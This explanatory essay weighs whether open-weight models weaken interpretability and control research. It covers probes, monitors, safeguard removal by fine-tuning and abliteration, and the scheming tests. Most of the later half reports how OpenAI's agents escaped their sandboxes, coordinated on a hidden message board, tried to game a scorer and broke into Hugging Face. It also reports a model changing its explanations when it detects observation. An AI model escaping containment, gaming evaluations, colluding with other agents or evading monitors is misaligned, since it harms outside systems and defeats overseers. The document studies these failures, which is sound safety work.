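# Whether open-weight models undermine interpretability and control research

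## What interpretability and control are, and what changes when weights are public

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds to an input. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, meaning that Anthropic keeps the weights and customers use the models through a service that it or one of its partners runs. The Kimi models from Moonshot, a Chinese company, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed American ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest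 problem*.

Interpretability and control are two fields of AI safety research. Interpretability researchers try to explain or predict a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Control researchers develop measures that an operator, meaning whoever runs a model and decides which precautions apply to it, can use to limit the harm the model could do even if its goals are bad. The tools from both fields help only if somebody uses them, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them decides whether to use those tools on their own copy. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces the value of both fields' work.

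### Degrees of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access levels from fully secret to fully public. A company can keep a model to itself. It can let people use the model through an app, or through a programming interface (an API) that lets other software send requests to it. It can also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the company's machines. All of these arrangements count as closed. A model is open-weight once anyone can download the weights.

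People often call such models "open source", usually inaccurately. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few limits on users. Most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have a restrictive licence and come with the code to run them but not the code to train them. People still disagree about which components a model must include to qualify as open source. Training data and code help researchers understand a model better, but the weights alone are enough to run and alter it. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could do the same, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025.

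### Interpretability

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. Much interpretability research looks for patterns in the activations, called features, that correspond to something a person would recognise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes one technique that begins by finding a direction in the activations that marks the presence of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Developers can then train the model so that its activations move away from that direction. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) identifies getting from numbers to concepts as a critical bottleneck.

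A second use is monitoring a model while it runs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain how Google DeepMind built monitors to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts through the model, recorded the activations at a layer near the middle, and trained a very small classifier, a probe, to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest kind of probe, if x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens of a prompt and w is a list of coefficients learned in training, then

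score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

and the system intervenes when the score passes a set threshold. An average has an obvious weakness, which is that a short malicious passage in a very long prompt barely moves it. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. Their best probes performed about as well as classifiers made from full language models. Letting a probe settle the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though with wide error bars. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. They did little, however, to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the defence.

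Interpretability could also help with auditing a model before release. Today's audits mostly examine behaviour. Developers and outside evaluators use automated tools such as Petri, in which one AI model invents a scenario, simulates the surrounding computer system, and records what the model under test does over many turns. The findings go into the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. But a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the test, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) points out that this directly weakens any conclusion about safety. Tom's Hardware reported that when OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 Astra model could evade oversight, the model began to recognise that it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly.

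Evidence from inside the model would, in principle, be harder to fake. Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that one hope for interpretability was that it would detect models that only appear aligned, but that the field had not yet achieved this. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited a proof of concept in which tools for analysing a model's internals helped evaluators find harmful behaviour, but they considered such methods still uncommon and unproven compared with other kinds of evaluation. The Gemini probes classify what a user is asking for, which is a narrower task and much easier than establishing a model's goals.

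### Control

Control starts from the assumption that training may have failed. Shah and colleagues compare the model to an employee the company does not fully trust: the model gets access only to what its task requires, the operator logs what it does, and other systems or people review suspicious actions. Operators can also confine a model to a sandbox, a computing environment closed off so that the model cannot directly affect anything outside it.

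OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a current version of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since moved to training its most advanced models without live internet access, and it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It relies most on containment early in development, when it knows least about how the model will behave. These precautions don't require the model to have good intentions, but they do require an operator willing to pay for them and put up with the inconvenience.

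### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses a model to cause harm, as when a hacker gets its help to attack a power grid. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims that its operator did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though the system has the information to know they are wrong. Extreme misalignment could lead to loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operator's wishes and nobody can readily stop it. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its weights to another computer.

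Shah and colleagues define both dangers by what the developer intended. That works well when a company runs its own model. Once other people run copies, the developer's intentions have little practical effect, and the operator's matter more.

Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a model that faithfully does what its operator wants will also do so for an operator who wants something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques could in principle avoid this. They write that robustness, control methods and especially good governance could reduce the misuse risk.

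The same tool can thus protect different people depending on who runs it. On a closed service, the company that operates the model uses filters and probes to protect the public from the user, who can't turn them off. With a downloaded model, the user is often also the operator, so nobody else can enforce these protections. If a company has a monitor watch for sabotage while an AI agent works on its software, the monitor protects the company from the model, whether the model is closed or downloaded. But someone who downloads the same model to write malware will not install the monitor, so it won't protect the victims.

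Operators who mean no harm can also put others at risk by being careless. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed a company that had no part in running the agents responsible. Precautions against misalignment protect outsiders as well as the operator, and outsiders lose that protection when the operator skips those precautions.

### What publication changes

Publishing weights has four main consequences for safety, all discussed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The first is that anyone can modify the model. Developers train most models, open and closed, to refuse harmful requests, and anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune that behaviour away. Another method, abliteration, edits the weights to suppress the tendency to refuse. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according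 to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also weaken safeguards by accident. And because open-weight models often pass through several hands, a well-meaning person may download a copy in which someone else has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger.

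Anyone who holds the weights can also disable any safeguard outside the model. A content filter, for example, is a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs. Some developers release one with their weights, as Alibaba does with Qwen3Guard and IBM with Granite Guardian, but the model runs without it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends such filters as protection against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made parts for companies that build products on open-weight models.

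A release is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) takes that loss of control as its starting point. Removing a model from the main hosting sites slows its spread and puts off casual users, and a developer can publish a safer replacement, but the developer cannot make anyone switch.

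Finally, nobody can monitor all use of an open-weight model from one place. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could see this because it oversees the system Claude runs on, and it banned and reported the accounts. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can monitor them in much the same way, but neither that company nor the model's developer can see the copies that people run on their own hardware.

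The table applies these changes to five common tools.

| Tool | Who must run it | Can the holder of a copy remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer, before release | Yes, by fine-tuning or abliteration |
| Input and output filters | The operator, alongside the model | Yes, by running the model without them |
| Activation monitors | The operator, with access to the model's activations | Yes, by not installing them |
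| Restricted permissions | The operator, who decides what the model can reach | Yes, by granting the permissions |
| Pre-release audit | The developer or an outside auditor | No, but the holder can change the model until the findings no longer describe it |

The operator of a model adds its filters, activation monitors and restricted permissions, so a willing operator can add them to a downloaded model too. An audit of a closed model describes roughly what customers will get, but an audit of an open-weight model describes only the version the developer uploaded, unless the auditors also test what the model does after hostile modification. The UK AI Security Institute considers such testing crucial before an open-weight release, but it remains rare. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025 and found such tests reported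 for only one, gpt-oss. Other developers may have run them without publishing the results.

The question of whether open weights undermine interpretability and control doesn't specify which danger or whose deployment is meant. The danger matters because a monitor that is useless against a malicious operator may work well against a misaligned model. The deployment matters because a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers wants its precautions to work, while a criminal with the same model does not, and a careless business may never think about them. Companies with closed models are also affected, because their own systems may have to operate alongside all of these copies. The dispute is therefore about whether publishing weights reduces the protection this research offers against misuse, misalignment or both, and in whose deployments.

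## The case that open weights undermine this research

In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Andrew Dickson (2025) argues that control research overlooks the deployments that may need it most. He writes that researchers design control measures for operators who want to keep their models under control and will take at least basic precautions. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and some of those people will take no precautions. One capable open-weight model is enough to create this danger, and no existing technical measure helps with a copy whose operator ignores it. If he is right, much of the risk would remain even if a company controlled its own models perfectly.

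Dickson calls control research extremely important, but he complains that researchers pay too little attention to operators who take no precautions, and that nobody has a plan for dealing with them.

### Careful and careless operators

Dickson illustrates control researchers' assumptions with *The Case for Ensuring that Powerful AIs Are Controlled*, an essay that helped to define the field. Almost all of it assumes that the organisations deploying powerful AI are willing to take basic precautions. Later work mostly looks for tests and safeguards that give a developer the most protection with the least delay. A control researcher replied to the post that there is good reason for this, because only a developer who wanted to reduce the risk would use such techniques.

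Many people worry that AI companies or governments will drop their precautions in a race. Dickson quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning, in the essay *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. Dickson shares the worry, but expects even racing companies and governments to have the money and motivation for some precautions. He expects less from individuals and organisations that build their own systems on downloaded models.

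Dickson's most vivid example is ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous developer took AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue a goal by itself, and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It did no serious damage. Dickson infers that someone will try any possible use of AI agents, however destructive. One prank doesn't show how many such people there are or how competent they are, but a few would be enough for his argument once models become powerful enough.

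Some operators will be hostile rather than careless. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, a follow-up post that criticises forecasters for leaving out open models, Dickson writes that North Korea, Iran or Russia may never train a leading model but could combine a downloaded one with their own hackers and military. This is mainly a misuse risk, but it becomes a loss of control if the operator gives an agent a destructive goal and deliberately gives up the ability to stop it. Dickson expects some people to do this too.

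A careless operator could also produce a misaligned model by accident. Dickson cites the *Emergent Misalignment* experiments, in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, such as by giving malicious advice and claiming that AI should enslave humans. If this happens to someone fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, nobody else can notice.

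Dickson also draws on tests published in December 2024 as *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. The researchers gave models small work projects in settings designed to reward deception. Some models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the systems overseeing them, or tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server. One of the models that schemed, Llama 3.1 405B, was open-weight. The tests therefore show that models can behave this way but give little idea of how often they would in ordinary use.

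The release of DeepSeek R1 matters to Dickson's argument mainly as proof that a company outside the reach of American regulators could publish a leading model with little warning. This Chinese open-weight model came close to the abilities of the leading closed models in early 2025. It also failed to block any of the 50 harmful prompts that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried on it. That result is alarming to anyone worried about misuse, but it is almost no evidence about loss of control, because a model that helps with every harmful request may have no aims of its own.

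### "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem"

In August 2024 Dickson spent a week at Constellation, a research centre, and asked several control researchers why they weren't more concerned about open-weight models. Their most common answer was that closed models would stay ahead, so dangerous behaviour would appear first inside a company and the world would have time to react before open-weight models caught up.

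Dickson calls this view "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem". In his summary, companies will collectively stop publishing weights once they see signs of danger, or governments will make them stop, so no model capable of causing a loss of control ever becomes public. He believes most researchers and policymakers hold some version of this view, though his evidence is largely conversations he had.

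The view is right only if a company reports what it finds, others agree that the finding is serious, every open-weight developer stops publishing weights, and governments act if one refuses. Dickson objects to each of these assumptions.

He doubted that a company would report the problem. Anthropic's safety policy, which he thought probably had the strongest disclosure commitments of any developer's, promised only summaries of tests and safeguards for models already deployed, and made no such promise about models still in development. Employees' accounts from 2024 also made him doubt that companies would keep their promises. He was predicting how companies would behave, and at least one company, OpenAI, did publicly describe its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in 2026.

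Even with full disclosure, researchers might disagree about what the evidence showed. There was no accepted definition of a serious control risk, and the experiments on scheming had divided researchers and received little attention from senior politicians. Dickson quotes Buck Shlegeris, a leading control researcher, who wrote in August 2024 that he wasn't sure evidence of dangerous misalignment would persuade developers to slow down or withdraw a model. Shlegeris had watched the public argument over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in which people disagreed even about what the bill said.

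Some developers might also keep publishing weights after others stop. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models should be safer against unintended harm because more people can examine them. A developer who believes this could take evidence of unintended harm as a reason for more openness. Dickson saw similar attitudes at DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba, and more than a hundred companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI in July 2026, according to Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations adds in *Can open weight models ever be safe* that developers decide whether to publish on their own judgment, without shared standards.

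That leaves governments, and Dickson saw no sign that they had committed to stepping in. California's SB 1047 would have placed what he considered modest requirements on open models. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, called it an attack on open source, and an industry group whose members include IBM, Meta and Intel raised similar concerns. If one state had this much trouble, Dickson saw little prospect of many countries agreeing quickly.

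A commenter on the post added that stopping at the first sign of danger may be too late, because people can add abilities to weights that are already public. When Meta released its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, nobody had a cheap way to make it reason at length before answering. By February 2025, the commenter wrote, anyone could do so by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples of such reasoning. If closed models learn to do AI research without human help, someone may find a way to give older open-weight models the same ability. A developer that tests a model before releasing it can only measure the abilities people know how to bring out at the time.

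### Why one open model may be enough

Dickson differs most from those who want fewer open releases on whether reducing their number would help. As long as the public has access to "even one powerful open model", he writes, the world runs roughly the same risk of losing control as if every model of similar ability were open, because a reckless operator needs only one. If Meta stopped publishing weights and DeepSeek did not, most people who would have used Llama could use DeepSeek instead. An agreement among nearly all developers to withhold weights would therefore achieve very little.

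Dickson applies the same reasoning to countries. A company in a country that banned open-weight models could work through a subsidiary somewhere that allowed them, and a loss of control there could still harm everyone. He also expects leaks. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of one of its Llama models with approved researchers, and within a week someone had posted them on the message board 4chan.

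The claim applies only to models of similar ability. If the only developer still publishing weights were two years behind the others, the world would have two more years to prepare. Which model is public can also matter when overall ability is equal. If one developer removed material about dangerous viruses from its training data and another left it in, the second model would be much more useful to someone seeking a weapon.

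Having the weights also doesn't give anyone the computers to run them at scale. Another commenter raised this point, citing *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. An AI system that had escaped its operator would need a great deal of computing power to run thousands of copies of itself, while someone seeking instructions for making a weapon and some help with laboratory errors needs very little. Dickson's argument is therefore stronger where a single copy could do enormous harm than where the harm depends on running many copies at once.

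The argument is also that technical protections don't reach downloaded copies of a model. Dickson returned to this in February 2026 in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a response to *The Adolescence of Technology* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei writes that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, runs a separate classifier that blocks answers related to biological weapons, and can refuse to serve dangerous customers. Dickson replies that none of these defences restricts someone who has downloaded a model. He complains that Amodei's essay of nearly 20,000 words never mentions open models.

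Dickson writes mainly about control, but his reasoning also covers interpretability when people use it as a safeguard, as they do with activation monitors.

However, his claim fits a hostile operator better than a careless one. A hostile operator will strip out whatever gets in the way, but a careless one will probably run the model more or less as its developer trained it. If interpretability research had helped the developer train a model with fewer bad tendencies, the careless operator's copy would have fewer of them too. Monitors, restricted permissions and human review aren't part of the weights, so the careless operator would still lack most of what control research offers.

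### Dickson's doubts about regulation

If technical measures can't reach the copies, governments might try to prevent publication. But Dickson begins the post by saying that he is not, in general, against open source AI and does not support regulating it today. He calls open source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods, and says he wants people to look for alternatives to regulation while there is still time.

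Dickson also doubts that a ban would work. It would have to be global, which would probably take the cooperation of the United States, the European Union, China and Russia. It would also have to be quick. He cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models trailed closed ones by about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months. Governments that waited for closed models to show dangerous abilities would have roughly that long to negotiate a treaty, pass laws and start enforcing them.

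Enforcement might be harder still. Governments have tried for decades to suppress pirated films and software and have largely failed. They punish possession of child sexual abuse material severely, yet it is still available in most countries. Dickson thinks governments would need extreme penalties and surveillance like the "High-Tech Panopticon" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described to keep people from sharing model weights. He considers this unrealistic unless a global catastrophe comes first, and stresses that he isn't recommending it.

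By 2026 he was at least as worried about the harm a ban would do as about the danger of open models. He wrote that open models are one of the few checks on the power of the leading AI companies, and that losing them would be tragic. He wants neither catastrophic risk nor intrusive control, and asks researchers to find an alternative to both. People who cite his account of the danger to support a ban also have to answer his objections to one.

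### Others who accept part of the argument

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees with Dickson about the technical problem. He describes open-weight AI as "impossible to permanently align" against misuse or loss of control, because anyone can download a model and retrain it. But he calls himself neutral on open weights. He writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with open-weight models aren't undoing a solution that the big companies already have.

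Even if the companies did solve it, Alexander thinks that open-weight models would pose only a limited threat of AI takeover. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead. Aligned closed models could use that time to warn people and plan a response, and he expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards. He also notes that people who download a model can use it but can't improve it as a leading developer could. In 2016, before he and others understood how much computing power AI would require, he opposed OpenAI's plan to be open because he feared that anyone with a copy could become a rival developer.

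Dickson thinks this kind of answer relies too much on the lead. In a discussion of the scenario *AI 2027*, he asked why an open-weight model would not be worth mentioning in 2028 if a closed model with the same abilities is frightening in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that by then much more powerful closed systems would be able to find and stop anyone who misused the open model, though he said he wasn't confident. Alexander's position depends on a similar hope, so it would be considerably weaker if the lead shrank or defence turned out to be harder than attack.

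Alexander worries more about misuse, but he opposes campaigning for a ban now. He expects governments to act after the first serious AI-assisted attack, and believes that safety advocates who pushed for a ban before then would use up their political influence and lose. He would not take the same approach to a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He concedes that biological attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so the first AI-assisted attack might come only after AI had made such attacks far more deadly. He also wants to give open weights a chance because they let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms.

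Kim's main concern in *The Open-Weight Problem* (2026) is biological weapons. She argues that people who work on biosecurity should give open-weight models at least as much attention as they give the closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI. She is more hopeful than Dickson about building protections into the weights. In one experiment she describes, researchers added more text about well-behaved AI to a model's training data, which cut its rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. If that holds for larger models, a careless operator would benefit without doing anything. Kim warns that this work is at an early stage and that researchers have tested it only at relatively small scales.

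Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised similar concerns about misuse before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He found it hard to imagine a stable world in which developers keep building more capable systems with both civilian and military uses, without limits. He questioned whether a model that helps discover drugs should be open if it might also help someone create a bioweapon. He asked for a framework to govern such models.

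Other researchers accept that people can modify and misuse open-weight models but think the risk can be reduced. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025), who was lead author on the survey of open technical problems, repeated the survey's warnings about removable safeguards to an audience of safety researchers. He also said that open weights spread power more widely and make much safety research possible, and that both may be necessary for AI to turn out well. He proposed several ways to reduce the risk, such as publishing some of a model's layers and keeping the rest on the developer's servers, so that nobody could run the whole model without the developer. He said that researchers still have to make such arrangements secure and efficient. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise recommends "selective openness", and warns that poor decisions now could rule out safe openness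 later, when models may be more capable and harder to govern.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what it would take for unsupervised copies to undermine the value of control research. Suppose that there are m supervised deployments, each with a chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, and n unsupervised deployments, each with a chance q. If the events are independent, meaning that a disaster in one deployment makes a disaster in another neither more nor less likely, then

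chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^m (1 − q)^n

Here (1 − p)^m is the chance that every supervised deployment gets through the year without a disaster, and (1 − q)^n is the same chance for the unsupervised ones. Their product is the chance of a year with no disaster.

In a purely illustrative example, control research reduces the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1% in each of 20 supervised deployments. It doesn't reach another 200 deployments that are unsupervised. These might be individually less dangerous because they use weaker models or less computing power.

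| Yearly chance of disaster for each unsupervised deployment | Total risk before the research | Total risk after the research | Total risk if supervised deployments were perfectly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 26.0% | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 63.3% |

The research removes more than half of the total risk if each unsupervised deployment has a 0.05% chance of disaster, but less than a tenth if that chance is 0.5%. In the second case, even perfect control of the supervised deployments would leave a 63.3% chance of disaster.

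The research works equally well in both cases. It cuts the supervised deployments' own risk from 18.2% to 2.0%, and it raises the chance of a year without a disaster by about a fifth, from 74.0% to 88.7% in one case and from 30.0% to 36.0% in the other. The cases differ in how much of the total risk comes from deployments that the research covers. A company that improves its monitoring gets the same protection from its own models regardless of how many copies of other models are in circulation.

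The formula also helps explain why one open model might be enough, since n is the number of deployments, not models. If a developer withdraws its model and everyone who would have used it switches to another of the same quality, n does not change.

Dickson's conclusion follows only if the unsupervised deployments contribute a large part of the total risk, and their number alone doesn't establish that. In the example they outnumber the supervised deployments ten to one in both cases, yet the research is very valuable in one case and makes little difference in the other. The result depends on how likely a typical unsupervised deployment is to cause a disaster, which depends on how capable open-weight models are, how much computing power their operators have, and what those operators do with them. Dickson gives reasons to expect the risk to grow but doesn't estimate its size.

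His conclusion also holds only if the research leaves q unchanged. If developers used the research to train better-behaved models and then published the weights, q would fall for careless operators. It would fall further if well-controlled AI systems could help stop uncontrolled ones.

The formula also treats all disasters as equally bad. A closed model several months ahead of any open-weight model might do far more damage if it escaped. Supervised deployments would then account for a larger share of the expected harm than of the number of disasters, and the percentages would understate the value of research that made those deployments safer.

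Finally, the assumption that deployments fail independently is doubtful, particularly if most people use the same open-weight model. Copies of one model share its flaws, so they may fail in the same circumstances. If all 200 unsupervised deployments fail together or not at all, and each has a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.5% instead of 63.3%. However, 200 simultaneous failures would be much worse than one. Real deployments would fall between these extremes, because operators fine-tune their copies differently, connect them to different tools and give them different goals.

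## The case that the research still protects those who use it

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment and control, replied to Dickson's post *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, which had quoted him as doubting that AI companies would slow down. Shlegeris did not dispute that some operators will be reckless. He thought Dickson had confused how seriously researchers take that possibility with how much of their technical work is about it.

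Shlegeris studies techniques a developer could use to reduce the risk from its own misaligned models while still getting enough useful work out of them. His research assumes the developer is willing to use these techniques, but he added that he wasn't sure every developer would.

He also thinks the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have controlled or aligned their models, even while others run misaligned models without safeguards. The controlled models could help defend against attacks from the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research. This part of his reply depends on how well AI systems can defend against one another.

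If a company's own model might sabotage its software or break out of a test, the company has a reason to prevent that, whatever strangers do with downloaded models. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, Dickson calls companies' defences insufficient to manage loss of control worldwide, but those defences could still work well inside the companies.

The value of that protection depends on how dangerous a careful company's own models are. The scheming tests that Dickson cited used settings designed to reward deception, but a July 2026 case involving OpenAI's agents was not staged.

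### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. In much of this training, each agent (a copy of a model that uses tools to work on a task) was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions. On 12 May one of them left a note for other agents in an internal service that stored software packages. Others found similar notes, and the service became a message board. Two weeks later an agent used the same service to reach the internet.

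An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage on 4 July did not know about the message board. The agents had used the service so heavily that it stopped working. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and OpenAI restarted its tests of the models' hacking ability. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

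The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than it applies to the models it offers customers, to measure what the models could do. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These made up about a fifth of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

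Agents that were stuck began to look for solutions on other companies' systems. On 9 July one of them broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face. Over the following days they ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

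METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and written. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of one unreleased research model. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

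Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had found a general way to cheat within four hours, but some had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer actually made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

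Some agents recognised that they were out of bounds. One noted that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A third refused to take part and called a fellow agent's actions malicious, according to a passage a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*.

OpenAI restricted what the outside investigators could examine. It asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the two months in which the behaviour had developed and most of the attack on OpenAI's own cluster. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators took no payment, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond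 what the report disclosed. A LessWrong commenter still complained that OpenAI had set extremely restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The numbers of agents and their apparent motives therefore have outside support, but the account of what went wrong in training is OpenAI's own.

Other developers have had trouble with their agents too. METR has counted 44 cases of agents built by major companies that did what their users did not want, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases make it hard to dismiss the July attack as a freak event at one company. But the total doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out how often agents ran without trouble, and faking a result is usually much less serious than breaking into another company.

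### A danger that doesn't depend on public weights

OpenAI trained these models, kept their weights and ran them itself, so a ban on open-weight models would not have restrained them. Even without open-weight models, companies would still need ways to contain their own agents, and interpretability and control research would still be worth doing.

The attack does not show that open-weight models are safe. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon. Someone who ran such a model without a security team could face the same behaviour and might never find out.

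The incident also shows how much a willing operator's precautions can vary within one company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had security staff and monitoring systems, yet missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In its technical report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, the company already had a suitable tool and was not using it where it ran its least understood models. The outside investigators did not check the claim, because safeguards were outside their remit.

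Companies have good reason to relax safeguards that stop the model from attempting the task in such tests, since a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it can hack. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that watches for agents leaving the test. Control research can help a company keep precautions like this monitor when it has to relax the other safeguards.

### What OpenAI learned from monitoring

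Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system reads those steps and flags signs of bad behaviour. After the attack, OpenAI ran its latest monitors on the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model responsible.

The monitors showed that two kinds of behaviour became more common during the run. Agents cheated in elaborate ways, such as by searching for hidden files or for the code that would evaluate them. During its investigation, OpenAI found that one agent that was supposed to recreate a software package had broken into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. Agents that were supposed to work separately also shared data, which OpenAI believes began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams.

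The monitoring records showed that training had rewarded the cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more willing to try similar methods in the hacking tests. According to CyberScoop's report on the findings, OpenAI concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. An engineer who knew only about the break-in might have blamed a weak sandbox and built a stronger one, which would hold the model for longer but not make it less inclined to look for a way out.

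OpenAI then quarantined the model's weights, delayed its most advanced training runs, sped up its work on alignment training and committed much more computing power to chain-of-thought monitoring. The attack alone would probably have led it to quarantine the weights, but the changes to training depended more on what the monitors found.

The outside investigators relied on the same kind of evidence. The attack could have looked like an attempt to steal answers if they had seen only the agents' actions. But the agents' written reasoning showed that many already had the answers and were worried about the scorer. Hiding the answers better would therefore have done little to prevent the attack, while giving agents an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task might have helped.

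However, OpenAI's staff already knew what had happened when they adjusted the monitors to catch more of that kind of behaviour. The results show that the agents' reasoning contained signs of trouble during training, but not that the monitors would have raised the alarm in May. A conventional security alert finally exposed the agents on 19 July, eight days after they had first broken into Hugging Face's servers. The alert flagged unusual activity involving login credentials, and OpenAI began stopping the tests.

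Reading a chain of thought also differs from interpretability in the strict sense. The chain of thought is text the model writes, and it can leave out or misstate the computations that produced an action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has changed its explanations after detecting that it was being observed. A monitor that reads only explanations could miss a model that does this well, which is one reason to study activations directly.

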